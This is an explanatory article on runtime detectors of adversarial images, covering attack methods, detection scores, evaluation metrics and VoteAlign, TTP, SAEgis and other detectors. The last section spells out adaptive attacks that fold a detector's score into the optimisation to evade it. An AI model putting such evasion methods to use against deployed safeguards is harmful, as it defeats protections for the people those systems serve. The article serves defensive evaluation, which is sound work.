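# Detecting adversarial examples at runtime, and how much confidence a detector's verdict deserves

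## What a runtime detector decides, and four meanings of confidence

A machine-learning classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. A runtime detector works beside the classifier while it is in service and tries to flag altered inputs, so that the system can withhold its answer or send the input to a stronger check. Typical uses might include traffic-sign recognition in cars, the filtering of uploaded images and face-recognition gates.

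Most attempts to build classifiers that label altered inputs correctly had failed, so by 2017 many researchers had turned to detecting the alterations instead. A detector can also leave the existing classifier untouched, which suits an owner who has bought a model or can't afford to retrain it. The hard part is knowing how far to believe the verdict, since the figures reported for detectors, such as "99.97% detected" or "95% confidence", can mean quite different things.

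### An altered photograph, and how to measure the change

The standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's values by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record on the scale used by GoogLeNet, the image classifier they tested. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda", at 57.7%, to "gibbon", at 99.3%. These percentages appear beside the pictures in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The 99.3% is the network's own output for the class it picked. People also call that number "confidence", and here it is high even though the label is wrong.

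The attacker chose the shifts using the fast gradient sign method, which computes whether raising or lowering each value in the image would increase the classifier's error, then moves the value by a fixed amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where J is the error and ∇J its gradient with respect to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such small shifts are enough. Much of a network's computation consists of adding up weighted inputs. With n inputs and weights of average size m, shifts of size ε that all push the sum in the same direction change it by ε·m·n. The effect on the sum therefore grows with n, even though no single value moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

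The perturbation budget, also written ε, is the largest change that the attacker is allowed, and it means little unless the distance measure is stated. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value a little, while an ℓ2 budget also permits large changes to a few values. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests one detector at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. On those images, the ℓ2 budget therefore permits every change that the ℓ∞ budget permits, and many others.

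Four attacks recur in the literature on detectors.

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step many times and pulls the image back inside the budget after each step; "PGD-40" means 40 steps.
- Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced, starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
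- The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, and has a setting for how strongly the classifier must favour that class.
- AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD together with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and leaves the user nothing to tune.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It lowered accuracy below the published figure for nearly all of the more than 50 defended classifiers they tested. In their basic form, all four attacks target only the classifier. To evade a detector too, the attacker must add the detector's score to the quantity the attack optimises.

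### From a score to a verdict

Usually, a classifier labels the input and a detector computes a score for it, with a higher score meaning the input is more suspect. If the score is below a threshold, the system returns the label. Otherwise, it either rejects the input and gives no answer, or escalates it to a person or a check that uses more compute.

In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's design, the detector is a second network, the verifier, which receives the same image as the classifier. The score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier chose. If the classifier picks "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1 and the detector probably accepts the answer. The designers held back a calibration set of ordinary images from training to set thresholds. The threshold for "truck" is the score that 95% of the calibration images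 classified as "truck" stay below.

The response to an alarm depends on the application. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists human review for moderated uploads, a second proof of identity at a face-recognition gate and a safe stop for a car. Whether to wait for the detector before releasing the classifier's answer is a separate choice. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) detect altered inputs from the power consumption of a small chip while it runs the classifier, and describe two modes. A gated system holds the answer until the check finishes. A passive monitor releases the answer at once and raises an alarm afterwards, which adds essentially no delay but leaves a short window in which the system may act on an altered input.

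Either way, the verdict is a single yes or no. It doesn't restore the right label or identify the cause. Paul and Zuzak point out that failing hardware or a changed model can also shift the power readings. An accepted input may still be misclassified, since classifiers make mistakes on unaltered photographs too.

### Counting verdicts, and what an average can hide

At a fixed threshold, a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs it flags, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it flags. The counts below come from *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), which introduces a detector of the same name for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The paper compares VoteAlign with several other detectors. TTP, which uses CLIP's response to padding around the image, came closest to matching it. The attack was PGD-40 with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255.

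| Detector | Inputs | Flagged | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 100,000 ordinary images | 27 | 99,973 | FPR 0.027% |
| VoteAlign | 3,066 successful attacks | 3,065 | 1 | TPR 99.97% |
| TTP | 100,000 ordinary images | 89 | 99,911 | FPR 0.089% |
| TTP | 3,066 successful attacks | 2,930 | 136 | TPR 95.56% |

The attack started with 5,000 photographs and succeeded on 3,066. The other 1,934 are excluded because CLIP misclassified them before the attack or still classified them correctly after it. A detector's bypass rate is the share of successful attacks it accepts, which for VoteAlign was one in 3,066.

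Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary inputs. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random ordinary input, as *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) explains. An AUC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors in the laboratory because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

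The AUC can also be badly misleading. Suppose that every attack scores 0.8, that 97% of ordinary inputs score lower and that the remaining 3% score higher. The AUC is 97%. But an owner who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to set the threshold within that top 3%, above every attack, so the detector catches none of them. At a low FPR, the few highest-scoring ordinary inputs determine the threshold, but they have little effect on the AUC.

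When Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a Carlini–Wagner-style attack against their detector on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the AUC was 71.5% but the TPR at 1% FPR was 1.6%. At 5% FPR the TPR was 2.4%, which is worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random. Presumably the attacked images scored higher than most ordinary images but lower than the highest-scoring ones. With a PGD attack on the same collection, the AUC was about nine points higher (80.8%), but the TPR at 1% FPR was about fifteen times as high (24.8%).

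*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) states that "AUC is not a deployment figure". Its monitor checks for tampering with a surgical robot and makes 15,850 decisions in an hour of surgery, so even a 1% FPR would mean about 158 false alarms an hour. The same arithmetic applies to detectors of adversarial examples. The useful figure is the TPR at an FPR the owner can tolerate.

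### What the attacker knows

A TPR also depends on how much the attacker knew about the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines three levels of attacker knowledge that researchers have used since.

An attacker who is *unaware of the detector* builds altered inputs against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner call this zero knowledge. An attacker who is *aware of its type* knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute and attack that. The resulting inputs often work against the original too, because inputs that fool one network tend to fool others. An attacker *in full possession of the detector* knows its parameters and can optimise against the classifier and the detector together, which is called an adaptive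 attack.

The levels are ordered by how much the attacker knows about the detector. A detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it will do no better against attackers who know more, and there is no need to test a detector at the middle level if it withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they examined using adaptive attacks.

The term "white-box", meaning full access to a model, causes confusion here because a white-box attack may ignore the detector. Wan and Yang give their attacker white-box access to CLIP, but the attacks optimise only for a wrong label and ignore VoteAlign. Their 99.97% is therefore a result against attackers unaware of the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack their own verifier with full knowledge of it. On CIFAR-10 it accepts 57.2% of successful PGD attacks while flagging 5.55% of ordinary images.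 These results don't show that VoteAlign is the better detector, because the classifiers, images, budgets and thresholds differ and, most importantly, only the second attacker was trying to fool the detector.

### Four things that "95% confident" may mean

Someone who reads that a detector is "95% confident" could reasonably take it in any of four ways.

| Meaning | What it amounts to | Evidence it needs |
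|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack | Of the inputs that score like this one, 95% are attacks | Scores of ordinary inputs and of attacks, plus the base rate (the share of incoming inputs that are attacks) |
| False-alarm bound | The rule for setting the threshold keeps the FPR under a stated limit in 95% of calibrations | A calibration set of ordinary inputs, drawn independently from the traffic that the detector will meet |
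| Certified detection | Every successful attack within the budget raises an alarm; a percentage can only be the share of attacks that the proof covers | A mathematical proof about the classifier and the detector |
| Confidence interval | A range around a measured rate, from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples | Counts from a test set that played no part in building the detector |

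When an alarm goes off, most people want to know the probability of an attack, but detectors seldom supply it. Paul and Zuzak compare each power reading with readings from ordinary inputs and compute a p-value, the probability that an ordinary input would deviate at least that much. They set the alarm threshold at 0.00001 and describe the test as providing "quantifiable detection confidence for an input to be an AE" (adversarial example). The p-value can't provide that confidence, because it is calculated from ordinary inputs alone and measures only how rarely they look unusual. If no attacks ever occurred, every alarm would be false, however small the p-value.

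Errors in false-alarm bounds are harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold so that about 2% of a set of clean images score above it, and states that this ensures an FPR of at most 2%. That is true for the images in the set, but the FPR on later images may be higher, either because the set was unrepresentative by chance or because the traffic has changed. Wan and Yang account for the first possibility. Using 50,000 ordinary images, they choose a threshold by a rule under which the true FPR exceeds 0.1% in at most 5% of calibrations, provided that the images are independent draws from the traffic in question.

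Wan and Yang also report a second 95% limit in the same paper. They counted 27 false alarms in 100,000 test images and give 0.0372% as a 95% upper limit on the true rate. This limit is one end of a confidence interval calculated from the count. The 0.1% limit comes from the rule for choosing the threshold and would have been available before anyone ran the test. Both limits concern ordinary images. An interval for a TPR is just as easy to compute, but it covers only further attacks of the kind in the test, and an attacker can use another kind.

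Certified detection differs in that its guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues define a certified detector as one that flags every altered input within the budget that changes the classifier's answer, however the attacker found it. The guarantee does not cover alterations larger than the budget. As they note, a detector that flags everything meets this definition, so a certificate has to be judged together with the detector's FPR. Their fully certified detector on CIFAR-10 rejects 10.5% of ordinary images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at a budget of 0.5.

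### The short answer

With enough ordinary inputs from the right source, an owner can be fairly sure that the FPR will stay under its limit, at least until the traffic changes. Detection rates deserve much less trust. A high TPR against attackers who ignore the detector is a reasonable requirement, but it is poor evidence about an attacker who has studied the detector. Proofs that cover such an attacker have so far held only for small budgets or required refusing many inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) indicates a theoretical reason not to expect an easy solution, which is that detection doesn't avoid the problem that defeated the robust classifiers. An alarm can justify inspecting an input more closely, and how closely depends on how common attacks are and what resources the inspection takes. If the attacker may know how the detector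 works, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the input is safe.

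## Choosing the signal: how detectors tell altered inputs from ordinary ones

A detector needs a score that attacks change but that stays fairly steady across ordinary photographs. The image itself is a poor source for this score because attackers leave it almost unchanged. Most detectors therefore compute the score from the classifier's output probabilities or inner layers, sometimes after changing the image slightly to see how the classifier responds.

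### Classifier confidence and energy

The signal that requires the least computation comes from probabilities the classifier already produces. A classifier computes a number z, the logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A detector can use one minus the largest probability as its score, because an attack that pushes an image just across the boundary between two classes should leave their probabilities close together.

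Energy, defined as −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) where the zⱼ are the logits, is a variant that keeps information softmax discards. Higher energy is more suspect. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but does not change the probabilities. Classifiers tend to produce larger logits for images like those they trained on, so the overall size of the logits may indicate how familiar an image is.

An attack can push an input well past the decision boundary, making the classifier confident in the wrong class. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi tested a small classifier on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Its mean confidence was 75.5% on ordinary photographs and 99.7% on images altered with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random starting point. They had tuned their attacks to produce confident errors, as any attacker could. A rule that flags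 low confidence would accept nearly all of those altered images.

The signal's performance also varies widely between datasets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested it on CLIP-style models. Against a Carlini–Wagner attack, with the same type of image encoder, the AUC was 99.98% on one photo dataset (Tiny-ImageNet) and 62.6% on another (STL-10).

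### Distance from ordinary inputs

The later layers of a classifier turn an image into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the vectors for images of one class form a cluster. To change the label from "panda" to "gibbon", an attack has to move the image's vector out of the panda cluster, and it may land where the vectors of ordinary images seldom do. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) measures how unusual that location is with the Mahalanobis distance, computed as follows.

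1. Run the N training images through the classifier and record the feature vector f(x) of each one.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c. Then pool every image's deviation from its own class mean into one covariance matrix, Σ = (1/N) · sum over all images of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ. This matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For a new input, compute D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), the squared distance to the nearest class.

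Lee and colleagues use −D(x) as a measure of normality, so D(x) is higher for more suspect inputs. The factor Σ⁻¹ scales the distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A shift of 5 adds 25 to D in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second, whereas Euclidean distance would treat the two shifts alike.

All classes share one covariance matrix because there are usually too few examples to estimate one for each class, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. With 512 features, a single matrix already has over 131,000 distinct entries.

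Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the same feature vectors to estimate how many directions the data spread out in around a point. The estimate is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid. Ordinary images are thought to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space. An input that an attack has pushed off this surface should have neighbours in more directions, which raises the estimate.

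Lee and colleagues combine Mahalanobis distances from several layers, and they need attacked images to learn how much weight each layer should get. To see how much this matters, they learned the weights once from the attack under test and once from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alone. They did the same for LID and for an older detector that combines the density of ordinary inputs near the feature vector with the classifier's confidence. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10 for one of their classifiers:

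| Score | BIM, weights from BIM | BIM, weights from FGSM | Carlini–Wagner, weights from Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner, weights from FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | 96.8% | 3.1% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| LID | 99.7% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

An AUC of 3.1% means that BIM images almost always scored lower than ordinary ones. Differences in confidence probably explain the reversal. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured mean confidences of 92.2% for ordinary images, 84.8% for FGSM images and 95.3% for BIM images. A detector that learns from FGSM images to treat low confidence as suspicious will therefore classify BIM images as normal. The Mahalanobis distance transferred much better, at least between these attacks.

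### Change under a transformation

An attack tunes its alteration to exact pixel values, so a mild edit may undo the alteration while hardly affecting an ordinary photograph. Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced, classifies the image before and after several such edits and measures the largest change:

score(x) = max over k of ‖g(x) − g(sₖ(x))‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities, sₖ is one of the edits ("squeezers"), and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a three-class model gives an attacked image probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 before an edit and 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 after it. The score for that edit is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50. An ordinary image whose probabilities change from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06 scores 0.12.

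On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues used three squeezers. One reduces each colour value from 8 bits to 5, another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window, and the third averages similar patches from different parts of the image. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to 5 bits, they multiplied it by 31, rounded the result and divided by 31. Values of 0.520 and 0.528 both become 16/31, so an alteration of 0.008 disappears. But 0.530 becomes 16/31 and 0.538 becomes 17/31, so the same alteration grows to 0.032. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation. It also describes a simpler rule that flags an image whenever its label changes after squeezing. This rule has no threshold, so the owner can't accept more missed attacks to get fewer false alarms.

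At a threshold of 1.21, feature squeezing caught 85.9% of successful attacks on ImageNet and flagged 8.3% of ordinary images. The detection rate varied widely by attack. It was at least 91% for every version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 64% for BIM and 43% for FGSM, the oldest and crudest attack in the test. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger alterations, which squeezing does not remove.

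In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) detect attacked images by adding a border around the picture. They pass the image through CLIP's image encoder with and without the border and compute the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They flag the image if the similarity is 0.8 or less. They say the attack draws CLIP's attention to the wrong parts of the picture and the border partly restores it, so adding the border to an attacked image changes the image's feature vector a lot. A very large border disturbs ordinary images as well.

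Averaged over eight collections, the detector's accuracy against 100-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 was 98.5% with a black border and 95.8% with a random one. But accuracy combines false positives and missed attacks, so if half the test images were ordinary, an accuracy of 98.5% could mean a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 3%.

It isn't safe to assume that attacked images are always the fragile ones. Li and colleagues also tested an earlier defence, TTC, which relies on attacked images being *more* stable than ordinary ones when someone adds slight noise. So the type of edit can determine which direction is suspicious. (TTC detected attacks poorly in their tests.)

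A detector can also edit an image by filtering its frequencies, removing either the broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies) or the fine detail (high frequencies). The CSR method compares CLIP's features before and after such filtering. How well this works depends on whether the filter removes the frequencies that the attacker altered.

### A second trained classifier

One can train a network to tell ordinary images from attacked ones instead of designing a score. An early design by Metzen and colleagues attached such a network to a middle layer of the classifier and left the classifier unchanged. Xu and colleagues object that training takes many attacked images and that the network may learn features specific to the attacks used in training.

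The response-profile detector from Vashagh and Razavi-Far allows a check on the second point. It uses CLIP to compare the image with 70 general text prompts on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, then passes 43 numbers summarising the similarities to a small network. On CIFAR-10, with one of the encoders, the detector reached an AUC of 99.6% when trained and tested on the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 90.4% when trained on PGD and tested on Carlini–Wagner. Most of its ability carried over to an attack it had not been trained on, but the first figure alone would have overstated its performance there.

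A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers also creates a maintenance problem because, as *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) points out, it is tied to that classifier. A replacement classifier may have layers of a different size, and even layers of the same size will represent images differently. Detectors that work from the image alone, such as A4D, avoid this problem. A4D scores an image by its similarity to written descriptions of the traces that attacks leave.

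### Sparse autoencoders in vision-language models

Unlike CLIP, some vision-language models write text about an image, and an attack can make them describe something that isn't in it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* introduces SAEgis, a detector for these models built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents one layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, then reconstructs the activity from them. In SAEgis, the list has 32,768 features, of which up to 64 can be active at once. The autoencoder is trained on general image data, without attacked images. SAEgis then uses up to 800 ordinary images and 100 attacked ones to find features that respond to attacks. For each feature, it multiplies the peak strength in an image by log(1 + n), where n is the number of image tokens (roughly,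 patches of the image) in which the feature is active. It subtracts the average of this value for ordinary images from the average for attacked images and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences. The detector's score for an image is the average number of these features active per token.

Attacked images could be distinguished from ordinary ones by which features became active, while the reconstruction error was almost the same for both.

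The choice of layer mattered a great deal. At the layer that passes visual information to the language part of the model, the detector caught 95 of 100 everyday photographs altered by M-Attack when its features were chosen using that same attack. When they were chosen using an older attack, SSA-CWA, it caught only 35. Using features chosen with SSA-CWA at the first block of the vision part instead raised the number to 91, and averaging the scores from three layers raised it to 99. This is probably because different attacks leave similar traces in fine texture, which early layers represent, but differ more in how they affect the meaning of the image.

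When the three-layer detector was set up using medical images and tested on everyday ones, it still caught 99 of 100 M-Attack images. But the reported precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 10 of the 100 unaltered images, against a target of 2%.

### VoteAlign: three scores and a confirmation

VoteAlign combines several of these ideas. If an ordinary image scores higher than an attack, no threshold on that single score can accept the image and flag the attack. Wan and Yang therefore try to improve the ranking, then use a separate test to remove some of the remaining false alarms.

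The version of CLIP in their main experiments processes an image in 12 blocks, each of which updates a summary of 768 numbers. VoteAlign copies the summary after blocks 4, 8 and 12, giving 2,304 numbers in all. CLIP computes these anyway when it classifies the image, so one encoding serves both purposes. Three small scoring functions, or heads, then work on the copies:

- Head 1 is a small neural network that takes all 2,304 numbers.
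- Head 2 is a weighted sum of the same numbers.
- Head 3 is a small neural network that takes only the 768 numbers from the last block.

Wan and Yang train each of the three heads separately to tell ordinary photographs from copies altered by PGD, using 8,000 pairs of original and copy. For heads 2 and 3, they also pick out the hardest ordinary training images at regular intervals, the 1% that score highest, and add a penalty of log(1 + exp(1 + s(ordinary) − s(attack))) for pairs of these images and attacks. The penalty is about 0.02 if the attack scores 5 points higher and about 2.1 if the ordinary image scores 1 point higher. Head 3 also learns to rank each altered copy above its own original.

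The three heads produce scores on different scales, so Wan and Yang subtract a reference value for ordinary images from each score and divide by the interquartile range of ordinary scores. They then average the three results. If the average is above the threshold, the image becomes a candidate for an alarm.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) then checks the alarm. The SVM is a flat boundary through the space of 2,304 numbers, fitted to separate ordinary training images from PGD attacks. If the image lies on the ordinary side, VoteAlign accepts it despite its high average. Because the SVM can only cancel alarms, it may cancel a correct one, and it cannot catch an attack that the average missed.

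In ten complete refits of the detector, the SVM cut false alarms by 62%, from roughly 77 to 29 per 100,000 ordinary images, while missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

The SVM also worked well without the heads, catching 99.98% of the attacks with about 48 false alarms per 100,000. VoteAlign therefore seems to succeed mostly because CLIP's inner layers represent PGD images so differently from ordinary ones that a flat boundary fitted with attacked examples nearly separates them. The heads mainly reduce a false-alarm rate that was already low.

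### Eight detectors at a 0.1% false-positive target

Wan and Yang compared VoteAlign with seven other detectors on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255. They set each detector's threshold by the same rule on the same ordinary images and kept it fixed for all five attacks. One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy (CE), the usual training error, and the other maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which compares gaps between logits.

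| Detector | Signal | FPR | PGD-40 | PGD-100 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | Feature change at several noise levels | 0.053% | 13.80% | 10.80% | 0.10% | 53.91% | 0.26% |
| GeoLID | LID in several layers | 0.096% | 22.31% | 26.94% | 27.07% | 12.59% | 26.65% |
| ResidualDiag | Residual features | 0.080% | 19.37% | 27.14% | 40.44% | 4.78% | 40.90% |
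| ResidualMSE | Residual features | 0.084% | 18.30% | 25.44% | 38.52% | 4.68% | 39.27% |
| Feature squeezing | Change after squeezing | 0.079% | 21.46% | 29.26% | 35.75% | 34.77% | 36.56% |
| CSR | Change after frequency filtering | 0.099% | 76.55% | 93.64% | 98.79% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| TTP | Change after padding | 0.089% | 95.56% | 98.76% | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| VoteAlign | Trained heads and SVM | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

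VoteAlign had an advantage because its heads and SVM were trained on PGD images at the same budget used in the test, whereas most of the other detectors were trained on no attacked images. The amount of training data doesn't seem decisive, since VoteAlign still missed only about 10 of the 3,066 PGD-40 attacks when trained on 256 pairs instead of 8,000. The similarity between the training and test attacks is a more serious concern, because PGD and APGD are closely related and the budget never changed.

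Wan and Yang's strict false-alarm target of 0.1% accounts for much of the difference between the detectors. Feature squeezing had an AUC of 94% in tests by Xu and colleagues, but here it catches about a fifth of PGD-40 attacks. The classifier and attacks also differ, so the target can't be the whole explanation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far provide a clearer comparison, because they removed parts of their response-profile detector and repeated the same test on CIFAR-10. One reduced version had an AUC of 94.7%, only four points below the full detector's 98.7%. But at an FPR of 5%, which is fifty times Wan and Yang's target, it caught 74.1% of the attacks, almost nineteen points below the full detector's 92.9%.

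The results also depend heavily on the attack. With the same images, budget and threshold, TTP misses 0.2% of APGD-CE images and 41% of APGD-DLR images. CSR falls from 99% to 19%, while Defend-CLIP does far better on APGD-DLR than on anything else. A likely reason is that cross-entropy loss keeps increasing as the wrong answer becomes more extreme, so maximizing it drives the features far from where they started. The DLR loss doesn't change when all the logits grow in proportion, so maximizing it is less likely to move the features as far.

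This would also explain why TTP and CSR detect more attacks as PGD goes from 40 steps to 100. An attack that is more effective against the classifier can be easier to detect. For the same reason, a high score against AutoAttack is less reassuring than it looks. AutoAttack starts with APGD-CE and uses its other attacks only on images that are still correctly classified, which is probably why its results are so close to those for APGD-CE. An owner who tested TTP only with AutoAttack would see the 99.64% score but not the 59.08%.

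Wan and Yang did not optimise any of these attacks against a detector, and the detection rates for feature squeezing, Mahalanobis distance and SAEgis also come from attacks that were not designed to evade one. APGD-DLR evades TTP two times in five even though it was not designed to, and an attacker who deliberately kept the padded and unpadded features close together could probably evade it more often.

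## Attacking the detector before trusting it

Nearly all the detection rates in the previous section came from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can do much better with little extra effort. The detector computes a score from the image, and for most detectors the gradient of that score is as easy to obtain as the classifier's. The attacker can therefore use the same procedure to find pixel changes that raise the classifier's error and changes that lower the detector's score. Because the detector doesn't change in response, an attacker with a copy of it can also test images for as long as necessary and submit only those that pass.

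### Adding the score to the attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · s(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the classifier's error, s the detector's score and ε the perturbation budget. The weight λ sets how much escaping the detector matters relative to fooling the classifier. The only change to PGD is that each step follows the combined gradient.

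If λ is too small, the image fools the classifier but sets off the alarm. If it is too large, the attack lowers the detector's score without changing the label. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) measured the effect of λ on attacks against its own detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. The detector combines an estimate of how close the image is to a class boundary, the change in the output probabilities when the image is flipped or cropped, and energy. The attack used 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, with the two gradients scaled to the same length so that λ alone set the balance. The table gives, for four classifiers, the share of 2,000 images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted at an FPR of 5%.

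| Classifier | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best weight λ for each classifier, between 86% and 99% of the images got past TriScore. Gursoy and Mansard say that their detector is not robust to this attack. A tester who tried only λ = 2 would have concluded that TriScore stops most adaptive attacks.

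Carlini and Wagner found a way to avoid choosing λ, at least for detectors that are themselves neural networks. They merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". Suppose that the classifier has N classes with logits Z(x)ᵢ, and that the detector's own logit D(x) is positive when it flags the image. The combined function is

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

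G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

If the classifier's largest logit is 7, for "truck", and D(x) is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 and wins, so G outputs "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class gets 3.5 and G outputs "truck". The attacker can now run an ordinary attack on G and aim for a wrong class. If G labels an image "truck", the classifier also labels it "truck" and the detector accepts it. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear, and gradient methods work badly on a quantity that varies by several orders of magnitude from one image to the next.

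An attacker can evade some detectors by getting past only one of their checks. VoteAlign, for example, raises an alarm only if the average of its three heads is above the threshold and its SVM also flags the input. The SVM looks easier to evade because it is a weighted sum of features from inside CLIP, but Wan and Yang did not try attacking it alone. Raising an alarm when either check fires would force the attacker to evade both, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

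### The detectors that failed in 2017 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest alteration that would defeat each of the ten detectors they tested, so a useful detector should at least have forced them to make larger changes. Five of the ten had no such effect, three had a slight one, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten, by Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner built against the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Gong and colleagues built a similar detector as a separate network, which caught 98% of attacks built against the classifier alone. Attacks on the combined function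 G always got past it, at an average distortion of 2.31.

Keeping the trained detector secret made little difference. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Grosse's design on separate halves of the data, attacked one copy and tested the resulting images on the other. The attack worked 98% of the time with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure without any detector.

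The detector by Feinman and colleagues resisted best. It switches off random parts of the network (dropout), classifies the image many times and flags it if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the combined function G, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. That result overstated the detector's robustness, because the attack had failed for a technical reason. The detector measures variation in the probabilities, which change by orders of magnitude, so no setting of the optimiser worked well. Carlini and Wagner then removed the detector's score from the objective and looked for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with different random parts switched off. If nearly every copy gives the same wrong answer, the predictions hardly vary and the detector does not flag the image. That attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed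 about five times the usual distortion, though people still could not see the change.

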